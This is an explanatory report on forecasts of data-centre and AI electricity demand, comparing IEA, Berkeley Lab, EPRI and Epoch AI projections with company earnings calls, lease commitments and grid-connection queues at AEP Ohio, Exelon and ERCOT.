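These figures are for a single training run. To estimate a country's demand from them, a forecaster has to guess how many companies will train such models at once and how much computing will go to inference, the everyday running of finished models. The IEA says inference already uses more energy than training, so figures for training alone leave out the larger part of the total.

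### Adding up announced projects

CSIS used a count of individual sites by the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that more than 80 GW of data centres in various stages of development could open in the United States by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. All American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023.

It is uncertain how much electricity SemiAnalysis's 80 GW would use in a year. Running at full power all year, 80 GW would use about 700 TWh. SemiAnalysis may have counted only the computing equipment, in which case cooling and losses would add about a fifth and bring the total to 840 TWh. But the world's data centres use a little under half of their capacity on average, and at that rate the total, including cooling and losses, would be about 390 TWh.

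The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of announced data-centre projects to go ahead, so announcements overstate future demand. Requests for grid connections overstate it in the same way.

### The current figures

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%. The 2025 figure is 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

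The International Energy Agency's projection of data-centre electricity demand in 2030 has changed little. In April 2025 the agency expected about 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan's total consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later it expected about 950 TWh, and the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised this to about 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Reaching 1,000 TWh would require consumption to grow about 16% a year from its 2025 level. The agency says the 17% growth in 2025 was in line with its projections, but one year is a short test of a forecast for 2030. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the November outlook, AI data centres will account for about 350 TWh of the increase, more than Great Britain uses in a year.

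Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in December 2024 that US data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028, or 325 to 580 terawatt-hours. The laboratory's figure of 11.8% for 2030, mentioned earlier, is near the top of that range. EPRI's white paper converts the 2028 range into gigawatts twice, once as 45–90 GW and once as 74–132 GW. The higher pair assumes that data centres use half their capacity on average, and the lower pair implies that they use roughly three-quarters or more.

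| Forecast | What it covers | Starting figure | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, world | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950–1,000 TWh in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | All data centres, US | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| CSIS, 2025 | New data centres, US | 176 TWh from all sites in 2023 | Over 80 GW and 800 TWh a year by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI data centres, US | 3 GW at the end of 2023 | About 30 GW in 2030 |
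| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | AI data centres, US | 5 GW in 2025 | Over 50 GW in 2030 |

EPRI supports its figure of over 50 GW with several calculations. If spending on AI grows only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts, American AI capacity reaches 30 GW. If chip production grows 70% a year, capacity reaches 70 GW. EPRI finds the broad agreement among its methods reassuring, but they all start from 10 GW and assume that half of AI capacity is American, so an error in either figure would shift every result.

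### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computers and the internet used about 8% of American electricity and could use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, led by Jonathan Koomey, found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high. The projection was also too high. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, although that figure leaves out the home and office computers that Huber and Mills had counted.

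A more careful forecast was also too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. In 2016 Berkeley Lab estimated that they had used only about 70 TWh in 2014, some 4% more than in 2010. There were more servers doing more work, but operators had learned to run several customers' programs on one machine and had moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient sites.

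Berkeley Lab then expected slow growth to continue, with consumption of about 73 TWh in 2020. It later estimated that consumption was 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. AI accelerators accounted for much of the increase. Forecasters had assumed each time that recent trends would continue, so their projections were too high before growth slowed and too low before it sped up.

Building power plants to meet the early forecasts would have been a mistake. CSIS notes that total American electricity consumption has hardly grown since 2007. That history may help explain why suppliers now hesitate to add factories, though this time data-centre consumption has already grown.

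The savings that kept consumption flat in the 2010s will be hard to repeat. The IEA gives a PUE of 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites and 1.1 to 1.2 for the best hyperscale ones. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its total electricity use by a quarter. Eliminating all overhead at a site with a PUE of 1.2 would save only 17%.

### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the first limit on the largest training run in 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. It assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving about 30 GW for AI, ten times AI's capacity at the end of 2023. The company with the largest share might then put about 8 GW into one training run spread over many sites.

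AI capacity has grown faster than the 2024 analysis allowed for. Growth from 3 GW to 30 GW required about 47% a year, which would have given the United States about 6 to 8 GW by the end of 2025, depending on whether the starting figure includes cooling. Epoch AI later estimated world capacity at 30 GW. If half of that was in the United States, the power system there had supplied about 15 GW, roughly twice what the analysis allowed for by then, and the limit it described was too tight, at least for the first two years.

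The power demand of individual training runs has stayed closer to the forecast. EPRI estimates 22 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4, which it dates to early 2023, and about 150 MW for the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI used for Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025. That is growth of about 2.6 times a year, close to the 2.4 needed to go from 27 MW in 2024 to 6 GW in 2030.

By early 2026, a shortage of memory chips was limiting the production of AI servers. According to the IEA, memory prices had risen about tenfold since late 2024, and stocks had fallen from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. Some companies ran short of electricity first, however. CSIS wrote in 2025 that hyperscalers could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

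None of this refutes Epoch AI's ordering of the limits, which was about 2030 and allowed for a shortage of memory and packaging in the meantime. But Epoch AI's estimates for the two limits overlap so much that either could bind first. It estimated that chips would allow training runs of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that power for a network of sites would allow between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30.

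### Why efficiency need not lower the total

AI's electricity use depends on three quantities:

electricity = tasks × computing per task ÷ computing per unit of electricity

Better software reduces the computing a task needs. The IEA cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. Better chips do more computing per unit of electricity. The IEA says these advances together have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year.

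Even so, electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. The mix of tasks has changed, and generating video or having an AI agent carry out a task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If the mix had stayed the same and the tenfold saving had applied to every task, that rise would have required at least 15 times as many tasks. The IEA calculates that answering all the world's ordinary internet searches with simple AI text would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

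Efficiency can also increase total electricity use by making AI cheaper, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Suppose better software halves the computing a task needs, and therefore its cost, and the number of tasks rises by a factor of 2^e, where e measures how strongly use responds to price. Total computing then changes by a factor of 2^e ÷ 2, so it falls by 29% if e is 0.5 and rises by 41% if e is 1.5. Nobody has statistics on AI use comprehensive enough to determine e.

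More efficient chips may do little to cut demand for power while companies keep increasing their budgets. EPRI estimates that computing per watt improves about 40% a year and computing per dollar about 30%. A dollar's worth of new chips therefore draws almost as much power as a dollar's worth bought the year before, and the power a company needs roughly follows its spending. Where the power supply is the limit, efficiency does not reduce consumption at all, because the owner uses the freed power to run more chips.

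Forecasters account for efficiency in different ways. Those who extrapolate training compute divide by efficiency, so assuming higher efficiency directly lowers their projected electricity demand. Those who count shipments add up the watts of the servers sold, so efficiency matters only if it changes how many servers customers buy. The IEA's High Efficiency Case assumes that models and chips improve faster than in its main projection but that demand for AI services is the same. It therefore shows how much electricity could be saved if there were no Jevons effect, in which cheaper AI attracts more use.

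### A forecast that already contains the bottleneck

The IEA's projection of 1,000 TWh takes constraints into account, so it does not estimate how much electricity AI companies would use if they could get it. In the November outlook, the agency says that shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption", Asianet Newsable reports. In April 2026, the IEA kept its projection almost unchanged because of financial and physical obstacles, although booming investment and a growing list of projects had seemed to justify a higher one.

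The IEA had already lowered its projection to 1,000 TWh to allow for bottlenecks, so it would be circular to conclude that power is no obstacle because planned electricity supply can meet that figure. It would also be circular to cite the modest projection as proof that power is holding AI back, since the IEA assumed the bottlenecks when it made the forecast.

Some of the assumed limits are not electrical. The IEA reports analysts' estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is broadly in line with the growth in the IEA's main projection. Memory supply alone might keep consumption near the projected path until then, even if every data centre could connect to the grid immediately.

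Epoch AI's 2024 analysis has a related weakness, because it estimated how much power the United States could supply from utilities' and analysts' forecasts of how much data centres would use. A utility that plans for 15% growth may be able to deliver more if customers ask and pay for it, so Epoch AI acknowledged that its figure was arguably conservative. Its conclusion that power would be the first limit reached therefore rested partly on a forecast of demand.

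None of the IEA's four cases isolates the effect of electricity limits, which would require removing those limits while keeping the demand for AI, the supply of chips and the available money the same. The highest, the Lift-Off Case, had consumption tripling to around 1,250 TWh by 2030 in the 2025 edition, but it assumes more chips and stronger demand as well as easier access to power.

EPRI's chip-counting trend, which has no explicit cap on power, gives some idea of how much the bottlenecks might matter. If AI capacity grew 64% a year from the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for late 2025, it would pass 200 GW before the end of 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA expects data centres to add 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI, which would bring AI capacity to somewhat more than 120 GW. Slow grid connections, scarce memory, cautious lenders or weaker demand for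 AI could each account for much of the difference.

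## What companies report: earnings calls, filings and industry surveys

Managers who order chips and buildings can see which arrive late, and they discuss this with investors on quarterly earnings calls. On these calls, a company's chief executive and finance chief present results and answer analysts' questions. Securities law punishes executives who mislead investors, so false statements are probably rare, but executives choose what to stress. Companies that rent out computing want investors to believe that customers are waiting for it, and companies that sell chips want buyers to order early.

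The table lists limits that executives have named since 2025. The October 2025 and July 2026 statements by Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, come from Microsoft's published transcripts. Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call* summarises her April answer. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, an Associated Press story, covers the July remarks by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Suffers Untimely E-Commerce Slowdown* covers his October call. The opening section gave the sources for the other statements, except the remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which needs a closer look.

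| Date | Speaker | Limit named | What it refers to | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Energy, in the long run | Electricity | Has invested in nuclear companies |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Slow regulation of data centres, power plants and transmission lines | Electricity and buildings | Wants faster permits |
| 29 October 2025 | Amy Hood, Microsoft | Space or power, not processors | Buildings and electricity | Rents out computing and must justify its spending |
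| Late 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Too few powered buildings | Buildings and electricity | Same |
| April 2026 | Amy Hood | Confident of supply, when asked about scarce components | Chips and other components | Same |
| July 2026 | Amy Hood | Demand above supply; dearer components | Capacity in general | Same |
| July 2026 | Andy Jassy, Amazon | Too little capacity; dearer memory | Capacity in general; memory as a cost | Rents out computing and must justify its spending |
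| By October 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Packaging, memory and optical links; power "increasingly" | Chips and memory, then electricity | Sells the chips |
| By October 2026 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Power, cooling and infrastructure more than chips | Electricity and buildings | Builds data centres; his company Tesla sells batteries |
| 29 October 2026 | Andy Jassy | Demand above capacity | Capacity in general | Rents out computing and must justify its spending |

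Microsoft and Anthropic talked about sites and power in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 Microsoft and Amazon were talking about the price of components. Ten statements from six companies are too few to establish a trend, and executives mostly answer what analysts ask them.

### The chips that Microsoft could not plug in

Nadella made the best-known of these remarks on a podcast. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was asked about the chance of a surplus of computing in the next two to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying that his biggest problem was power, or more exactly "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". Without that, he said, a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", which was his problem at the time. He lacked "warm shells",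 meaning empty data-centre buildings that already have power and the other services that servers need.

The headline described a shortage of powered buildings as a shortage of electricity. A shell can be late because the grid operator has not connected it, a transformer has not arrived or construction is behind schedule. Nadella did not say which of these was delaying Microsoft, or how many chips were waiting. His answer supports the claim that new sites wait too long for power, and it fits CSIS's account of hyperscalers that could not power the chips they already had, but it does not support the claim that the country generates too little electricity.

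Nadella had an incentive to describe a shortage, because it reassures investors who fear a glut of computing. But he also admitted that Microsoft had bought expensive chips it could not use, which is embarrassing for a chief executive. That makes his remark more credible than a general complaint about power.

Hood gave a similar account in October 2025, but described the problem as partly in the past. She told analysts that over the previous few years Microsoft had been short of "the space or the power" to install processors, rather than the processors themselves. The company was now shifting its spending towards processors. She still expected it to be short of capacity until at least the end of its fiscal year in June 2026, and said she had earlier thought it would catch up.

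It did not catch up. On the July 2026 call, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter and was on course to double its total capacity in two years. Doubling in two years means growing 41% a year, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also grew 41% that fiscal year. One would expect the two rates to match if Azure could sell only as much as Microsoft could build, but the match may be a coincidence, because prices and software efficiency also affect revenue. Hood credited some of the latest growth to efficiency gains, which she said the company had turned into sales within the quarter.

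Microsoft also said that, in its largest regions, it had nearly halved the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use. If chips were still accumulating because of a lack of warm shells, that time should have lengthened. The shortage of shells may therefore have eased in those regions, although Hood said Microsoft had also simplified installation, which could have saved time too.

The makeup of Microsoft's spending points the same way, but not conclusively. Processors and other short-lived equipment made up about half of capital spending in the September quarter of 2025, according to CIO Dive, and two-thirds in the June quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) puts the share at three-quarters in the September quarter of 2026. The share would rise if Microsoft had finally obtained its buildings and was now filling them, but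 higher memory prices also raise it without adding servers. In July 2026 Microsoft also began to assume that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. Under the accounting rules, this removes many building leases from reported capital spending, which raises the equipment share further.

None of these statements quantifies the shortage. In October 2025, Hood said that Microsoft's revenue could be higher if it had more capacity, but that it was hard to give an exact number. Managers can report which limit they have run into, but they seldom know how much they would gain from easing it slightly.

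Surveys of data-centre managers have the same weakness. A manager's ranking of power as the worst obstacle doesn't show how much more the company would build if it had enough power. Some sponsors also sell products to address power shortages. Bloom Energy, for example, publishes surveys on power for data centres and makes fuel cells for on-site generation.

Demand for Microsoft's computing capacity exceeds supply at the prices it charges. If it charged more, some customers would leave and the excess would shrink. Hood said in July 2026 that spot-market prices for computing showed how scarce it was, but that Microsoft wanted prices that would work for customers in the long run. Part of the shortage that Azure's customers face also results from Microsoft's choice to use some of its capacity for its own products and research.

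### Memory as a cost, power as a date

In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital equipment that year, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, gave the higher price of memory chips as the main reason, so most of the extra money buys no additional computing. He added that even with $220 billion, Amazon would not be able to meet all of that year's demand.

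On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast, according to a Chinese report on the call (Bao, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That is about 2.25 million accelerators a year, which would need almost 3 GW of new powered capacity a year at 1.31 kW each, the design load per H100 in the opening section. The estimate is rough because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and their power needs differ. Even so, Amazon must be finding space and power for gigawatts of equipment a year.

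Shortages of memory and power affect a rich company differently. Manufacturers sell memory on a world market, where an AI company can outbid a laptop maker. Hood expects Microsoft's revenue from Windows on new personal computers to fall by a high-teens percentage in the fiscal year to June 2027, partly because higher component prices are making the machines more expensive. The memory shortage therefore mainly raises Amazon's costs. Companies cannot buy places in the queue for a grid connection, and Nadella had to wait for powered buildings.

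Outbidding a rival does not increase the supply of memory, though. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading maker of the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators, expects the shortage to last through 2030, three years beyond the IEA's earliest end date. He benefits if customers believe this, since they will then sign long contracts at today's prices. Huang's list also includes advanced packaging, so Nvidia has a reason to reserve factory capacity early.

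Customers do seem to be reserving early. In September 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's counted the contracts for future purchases of goods and services at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which had risen from $528 billion to $1.57 trillion in a year, according to Yang's *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍*. Moody's does not separate out chips and memory in this total, and it notes that not every commitment will turn into cash spending.

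### Whether the money runs out first

The companies' accounts for the September quarter of 2026 show capital becoming tighter. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier, mainly because of AI. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion and that its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative, and its shares fell about 7%. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, 28% less than a year before.

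So far the large companies have kept spending. Jassy expects Amazon's capital spending to rise significantly in 2027 and says the company can pay for it. Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody’s says* (2026) reported in January that Moody's expected six companies to invest $500 billion in data centres during the year. By July Moody's was projecting capital spending of $785 billion for the same six, and about $1 trillion for 2027, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. The two figures may not cover the same spending, but a rise of more than half in six months makes a general shortage of capital unlikely.

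In July Hood forecast that Microsoft would spend more than $50 billion in the September quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion. Microsoft has cash to spare, so it was more likely waiting for equipment or buildings than short of money. One quarter is weak evidence, though, and Hood has warned before that spending varies with the timing of construction and leases.

Capital is a more immediate limit for weaker borrowers. Moody's rates Oracle two notches above junk, the grade at which many investors stop lending, and rates CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, as junk. Both depend on customers that rely on outside funding. Moody's notes that the big cloud companies have invested billions in AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend much of it on computing from the same companies. If investors lost confidence in the laboratories, demand for computing and funding for new capacity would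 shrink at the same time.

S&P, another rating agency, estimates that six companies will invest more than $7 trillion in AI and data centres from 2025 to 2030. S&P's Mark Habib warned that financing tied to data centres may create obligations the agency does not capture (EconoTimes, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*, 2026).

### Leases signed but not begun

Companies that rent data centres give more concrete evidence of their plans in the notes to their accounts. A tenant generally records a lease as a liability only when the building is available for use, and until then it lists the promised payments in a note. Analysts add up these payments to estimate how much space the largest companies have ordered but cannot yet occupy.

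*AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) gives Reuters figures for lease commitments not yet on five companies' balance sheets. Microsoft had the most at $329 billion, followed by Meta with $279 billion, Oracle with $260 billion, Amazon with $137 billion and Alphabet with $85 billion. The total was nearly four times the lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. Meta signed a further $68 billion in July. A blog post, *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), gives a later total.

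| Date of count | Who counted | Companies | Leases signed but not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moody's | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | $662 billion |
| July 2026 | Moody's | The same five and CoreWeave | Over $820 billion |
| August 2026 | Reuters | The same five | $1.09 trillion |
| November 2026 | Sean | The same five | About $1.3 trillion |

The counts use filings from different dates, which probably explains why Moody's July total for six companies is lower than Reuters' total for five companies a month later. All of them add up payments over many years without discounting the later ones, so they overstate the commitment compared with ordinary debt.

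By a rough estimate, $1.3 trillion would pay for 15-year leases on about 48 GW. This assumes that the rent just covers the buildings and electrical equipment, which cost about $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt according to Epoch AI's figures, or $27 billion over 15 years. With 19-year leases, the longest that Oracle usually signs, the same sum would pay for about 38 GW. The true figure is probably lower, because landlords want a profit and Amazon's total includes warehouses and aircraft, but it is still likely to exceed the 30 GW that all the world's AI data centres had in late 2025.

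Signed leases on this scale are better evidence of demand than remarks on an earnings call, because the tenants will have to pay. Oracle's leases mostly begin between its fiscal years 2027 and 2029 and run for 15 to 19 years. The company has warned that their length and price may not match its contracts with customers. Hood describes Microsoft's spending on land and buildings as flexible, since it can delay construction and order the costly chips late. Signed leases totalling $329 billion seem less flexible.

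Readers cannot tell from the total whether the buildings will have power on time. It grows when companies sign new leases, but it also stays high when old ones start late, because a site waiting for its grid connection is still counted. Moody's treats late power as a risk for lenders. Its *Power without delivery* argues that the AI boom is increasingly constrained by the availability of power, by transmission and by the time it takes to energise a site, and that a completed data centre may not yet be able to earn money. Moody's sells its analysis to the lenders it is warning, but the distinction between being built and being able to earn money is sound. Moody's thinks a late connection may do little harm to the loan if the tenant is a strong company on a long lease, so lenders can keep financing data centres that do not yet have power.

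## Requests to connect to the grid and how many are real

A data centre lease does not guarantee electricity, so someone must also apply to a utility for a grid connection. American developers have applied for more than a thousand gigawatts (GW), far more than anyone expects them to use. If planners provide for the whole total, they will build lines and power plants for data centres that never open. Requests that won't lead to a data centre also lengthen the wait for those that will.

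### From application to first power

AEP Ohio, a utility with 1.5 million customers, has published enough about its procedure for readers to follow one group of projects from start to finish. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered the utility to write a separate tariff, or published set of prices and terms, for data centres.

Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a developer who wants 25 MW or more must own or lease the land, or hold an option to buy it. The developer must also state how much power the site will finally need and pay for a study, which costs $100,000 for sites of 100 MW or more. Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid. According to a letter from AEP Ohio (2025) to applicants, they remove one line or transformer at a time and check whether any others become overloaded. They repeat this with two failures in a row, and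 check that the voltage stays within its limits.

A site can fail these tests even if its lines have spare capacity. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, supply a city that draws 900 MW at its peak. A new 300 MW data centre would bring the total to 1,200 MW, only 60% of what the two lines can carry together. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry 120% of its rating. The utility must therefore build another line first, unless the data centre agrees to cut its draw when a line fails. Several companies are now testing this arrangement.

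In Ohio, developers of 36 sites requesting a total of 13.0 GW paid for a study by the deadline of 8 September 2025. AEP Ohio concluded that none of the sites could have reliable service until a new 765-kilovolt line from Indiana is running, in about the last quarter of 2031. That line would be enough for 8.7 GW of the requests. The other 4.4 GW, all in the centre of the state, would need a second major project, for which AEP Ohio used 2033 as a planning date. PJM, the regional grid operator, will not invite proposals for that project until customers have signed contracts, so the developers of those sites had to commit without a firm date.

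Before signing, a developer also has to know who pays for the upgrades. Utilities can easily charge a site for equipment that serves only that site. If an AEP Ohio customer cancels, or delays by more than a year, it must reimburse everything the utility spent on the local work. Regional lines serve many customers, and utilities normally spread their cost across all of them, so households can end up paying for lines built for a data centre that never opens. AEP Ohio (2026) announced that the developer SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines for a planned 10 GW campus at Piketon, Ohio. That is $420 million per gigawatt, about 1% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt of AI data centre costs. Even with the developer paying, the utility does not expect power to reach the site until 2029.

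The contract binds the customer for up to twelve years. A customer that reserves 1,000 MW must pay each month for at least 850 MW once its site has finished growing, even if it draws half that. Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must also post collateral equal to half of its total minimum payments. The largest technology companies can avoid the collateral requirement, so it screens out developers who lack money as well as those who aren't serious about building.

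| Step | Dates for AEP Ohio's first group | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Application and fee | July to 8 September 2025 | About 45 days |
| Load study | 8 September to 7 November 2025 | 2 months |
| Contracts drawn up, offered and signed | November 2025 to about late January 2026 | 2½ months |
| PJM's review and construction | 2026 to late 2031 | Nearly 6 years |
| Growth to full load | From late 2031 | Up to 4 years |

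Studies and contracts took less than five months of the roughly six-year wait. Local connections take less time to build than the regional line, so AEP Ohio planned to build both at once, and the connection date depended only on the line. Developers in central Ohio had already been waiting because AEP Ohio had stopped signing contracts there when it reached the limit of the power it could import. The table leaves out that earlier wait.

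Even a signed contract secures only capacity on the wires. AEP Ohio owns no power plants and assumed in its study that there would be enough generation, so a shortage of firm power across PJM could still limit how much these sites can draw.

A site must also meet technical rules once it is connected. In *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025) compared the rules of seven American utilities and grid operators and found little agreement. Only Southern Company set a numerical limit on how fast a large site may change its demand, at 20 MW a minute. Demand from the 100,000-GPU cluster described in the opening section could drop by about 80 MW within seconds when its chips pause together. Under Southern Company's limit, that drop would have to take at least four minutes, so the owner would need batteries or software to smooth it.

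### What a thousand gigawatts of requests contains

By August 2026 developers had asked for 1,066 GW of grid connections for American data centres, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that this equals about 83% of the total capacity of the country's power plants. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28% of the requested capacity, or some 300 GW. Around 12% already has firm commitments and another 17% looks likely to get them (these shares do not add up to 28% because of rounding).

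Even the 12% comes to about 128 GW, more than the 80 GW of new American data centres that CSIS thought could open by 2030. However, a commitment to serve a site doesn't show how much power it will use by then, because many of these projects will open later and operators reserve more power than they draw.

Developers inflate the total by applying to several utilities for the same project, because they do not know which can deliver power first. They drop the extra requests later. If duplication were the only reason for the gap, a 28% share would mean that the average project appeared about 3.6 times. Some applicants have no project at all. TechRadar cites a *POWER Magazine* commentary describing investment funds, land brokers and shell companies that join the queue without a customer, hoping to sell land with a grid connection attached.

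An application costs very little compared with what it might be worth. For a 1 GW data centre, AEP Ohio's $100,000 study fee is about 0.0002% of the building cost. Requests have also grown. Jeanne Jones, finance chief of the utility group Exelon, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a typical one used to be about 50 MW and now often exceeds 1,000 MW. At that size, a handful of duplicates can add several gigawatts.

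### What happened when utilities asked for money

Exelon owns six utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, with nearly 11 million customers. Between early May and the end of July 2026, the data centre capacity it rated as having a high probability of being built fell from 18 GW to 11 GW, and its longer list of possible projects shrank from 43 GW to 25 GW. Exelon had begun studying applications in groups and then offering each developer a transmission security agreement, a contract that requires the customer to provide collateral and pay any shortfall in the revenue it promised to bring in. Exelon told analysts that this had "weeded out speculative projects".

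According to T&D World's *Exelon Weeds Out Data Center Pipeline*, about 4 GW of the 11 GW has passed that test, with signed agreements and around $1 billion of collateral. The other 7 GW counts as probable because its design is well advanced. The collateral comes to about $250 million per gigawatt, so a developer who kept requests open with five utilities for the same 1 GW project would need about $1.25 billion. This is why requiring collateral discourages duplicate requests far better than charging a study fee.

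The agreements may not explain the whole fall. In May, Exelon said that agreements backed about 8 GW, twice the July figure, so either some developers gave up projects after signing or the company changed what it counted. Stephen D'Ambrisi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, blamed local opposition to data centres and fear of higher bills. Bloomberg's *Exelon’s Data Center Pipeline Cut as AI Projects Face Pushback* quotes him as saying that some projects that were probable may be dropping out too. Exelon declined to give reasons for individual projects. Some may have moved elsewhere, as the Californian utility PG&E's list of proposed data centres more than doubled between March and June.

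Exelon had little to gain from publishing the lower number, and its shares fell 3% that day. Its count of probable projects was still about 11 GW at the end of October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026), which suggests that the cut had already removed most of the projects the new rules would exclude. Exelon kept its capital spending plan of roughly $41 billion, so it had probably never planned to build much for the projects it removed from the count.

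AEP Ohio had reported 30 GW of interest from data centres. Developers paid for studies of 13.0 GW of that and eventually signed for 5.6 GW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The utility took the drop as proof that its tariff had filtered out speculation.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, replied that the 30 GW had never been a forecast. Its president said that AEP had used the number with the press but not for planning. Slides that AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, gave to PJM support him on that point. They show an Ohio queue of 38 GW, of which AEP added only 11.1 GW to its forecast, or 85% of the capacity for which applicants had paid for a study. The same rule applied to the signed contracts would give 4.8 GW, so the contracts reduced the demand expected for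 planning by a little over half rather than four-fifths.

Some of the developers who declined to sign may not have been speculating. AEP Ohio had just told them that they would wait until late 2031 or 2033, and a company with chips on order could sensibly refuse and look for a faster site. The totals don't show how many of those who left had no real project, lacked the money or needed power sooner. AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the tariff took effect, and those customers do not have to meet its terms. Together with the new contracts, that makes almost 18 GW, in a territory where all customers together have drawn at most 10.5 GW in recent years.

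The departures should help the remaining applicants. Of the 5.6 GW, 4.8 GW is in central Ohio, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The line from Indiana was to have room for more than that, almost 5.5 GW of new projects in the area. AEP Ohio had promised to move later applicants forward if earlier ones dropped out, so those who signed may not need the second project, planned for 2033. New Project Media gives a date of 2030 for the signed projects, which is hard to reconcile with a line due in late 2031.

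PJM's forecasts have the same weakness. In September 2026 its independent market monitor, which watches for abuses and errors in its markets, told federal regulators that developers had already cancelled or delayed 4.0 GW of the data-centre demand PJM expected, or 42% of the growth PJM had assumed. A delayed project may still be real, though, and may be late because it has no power.

### Texas sorts its queue

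Texas has the largest known list of requests. By August 2026, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had requests from more than 1,800 projects for about 474 GW, over five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. About 90% of the projects were data centres. ERCOT had decided to study large users in groups every six months, starting with a group called Batch Zero, so that serious projects could connect sooner.

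On 3 August, before the study could start, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more that were ready to switch on. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT finished. A gas plant needs an air permit from that agency, so the order could also delay developers who planned to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity.

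For the audit, ERCOT sent a survey of about 130 questions to 461 data centres, covering subjects such as water, cooling, ownership, subsidies and plans for on-site power. It also began checking whether the Batch Zero projects were ready to build, by asking for permits and a deed or lease, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT had planned to make these checks while it studied the grid, but now it has to finish them before it starts the study.

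The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the result of ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September:

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Zero, top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Batch Zero, second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

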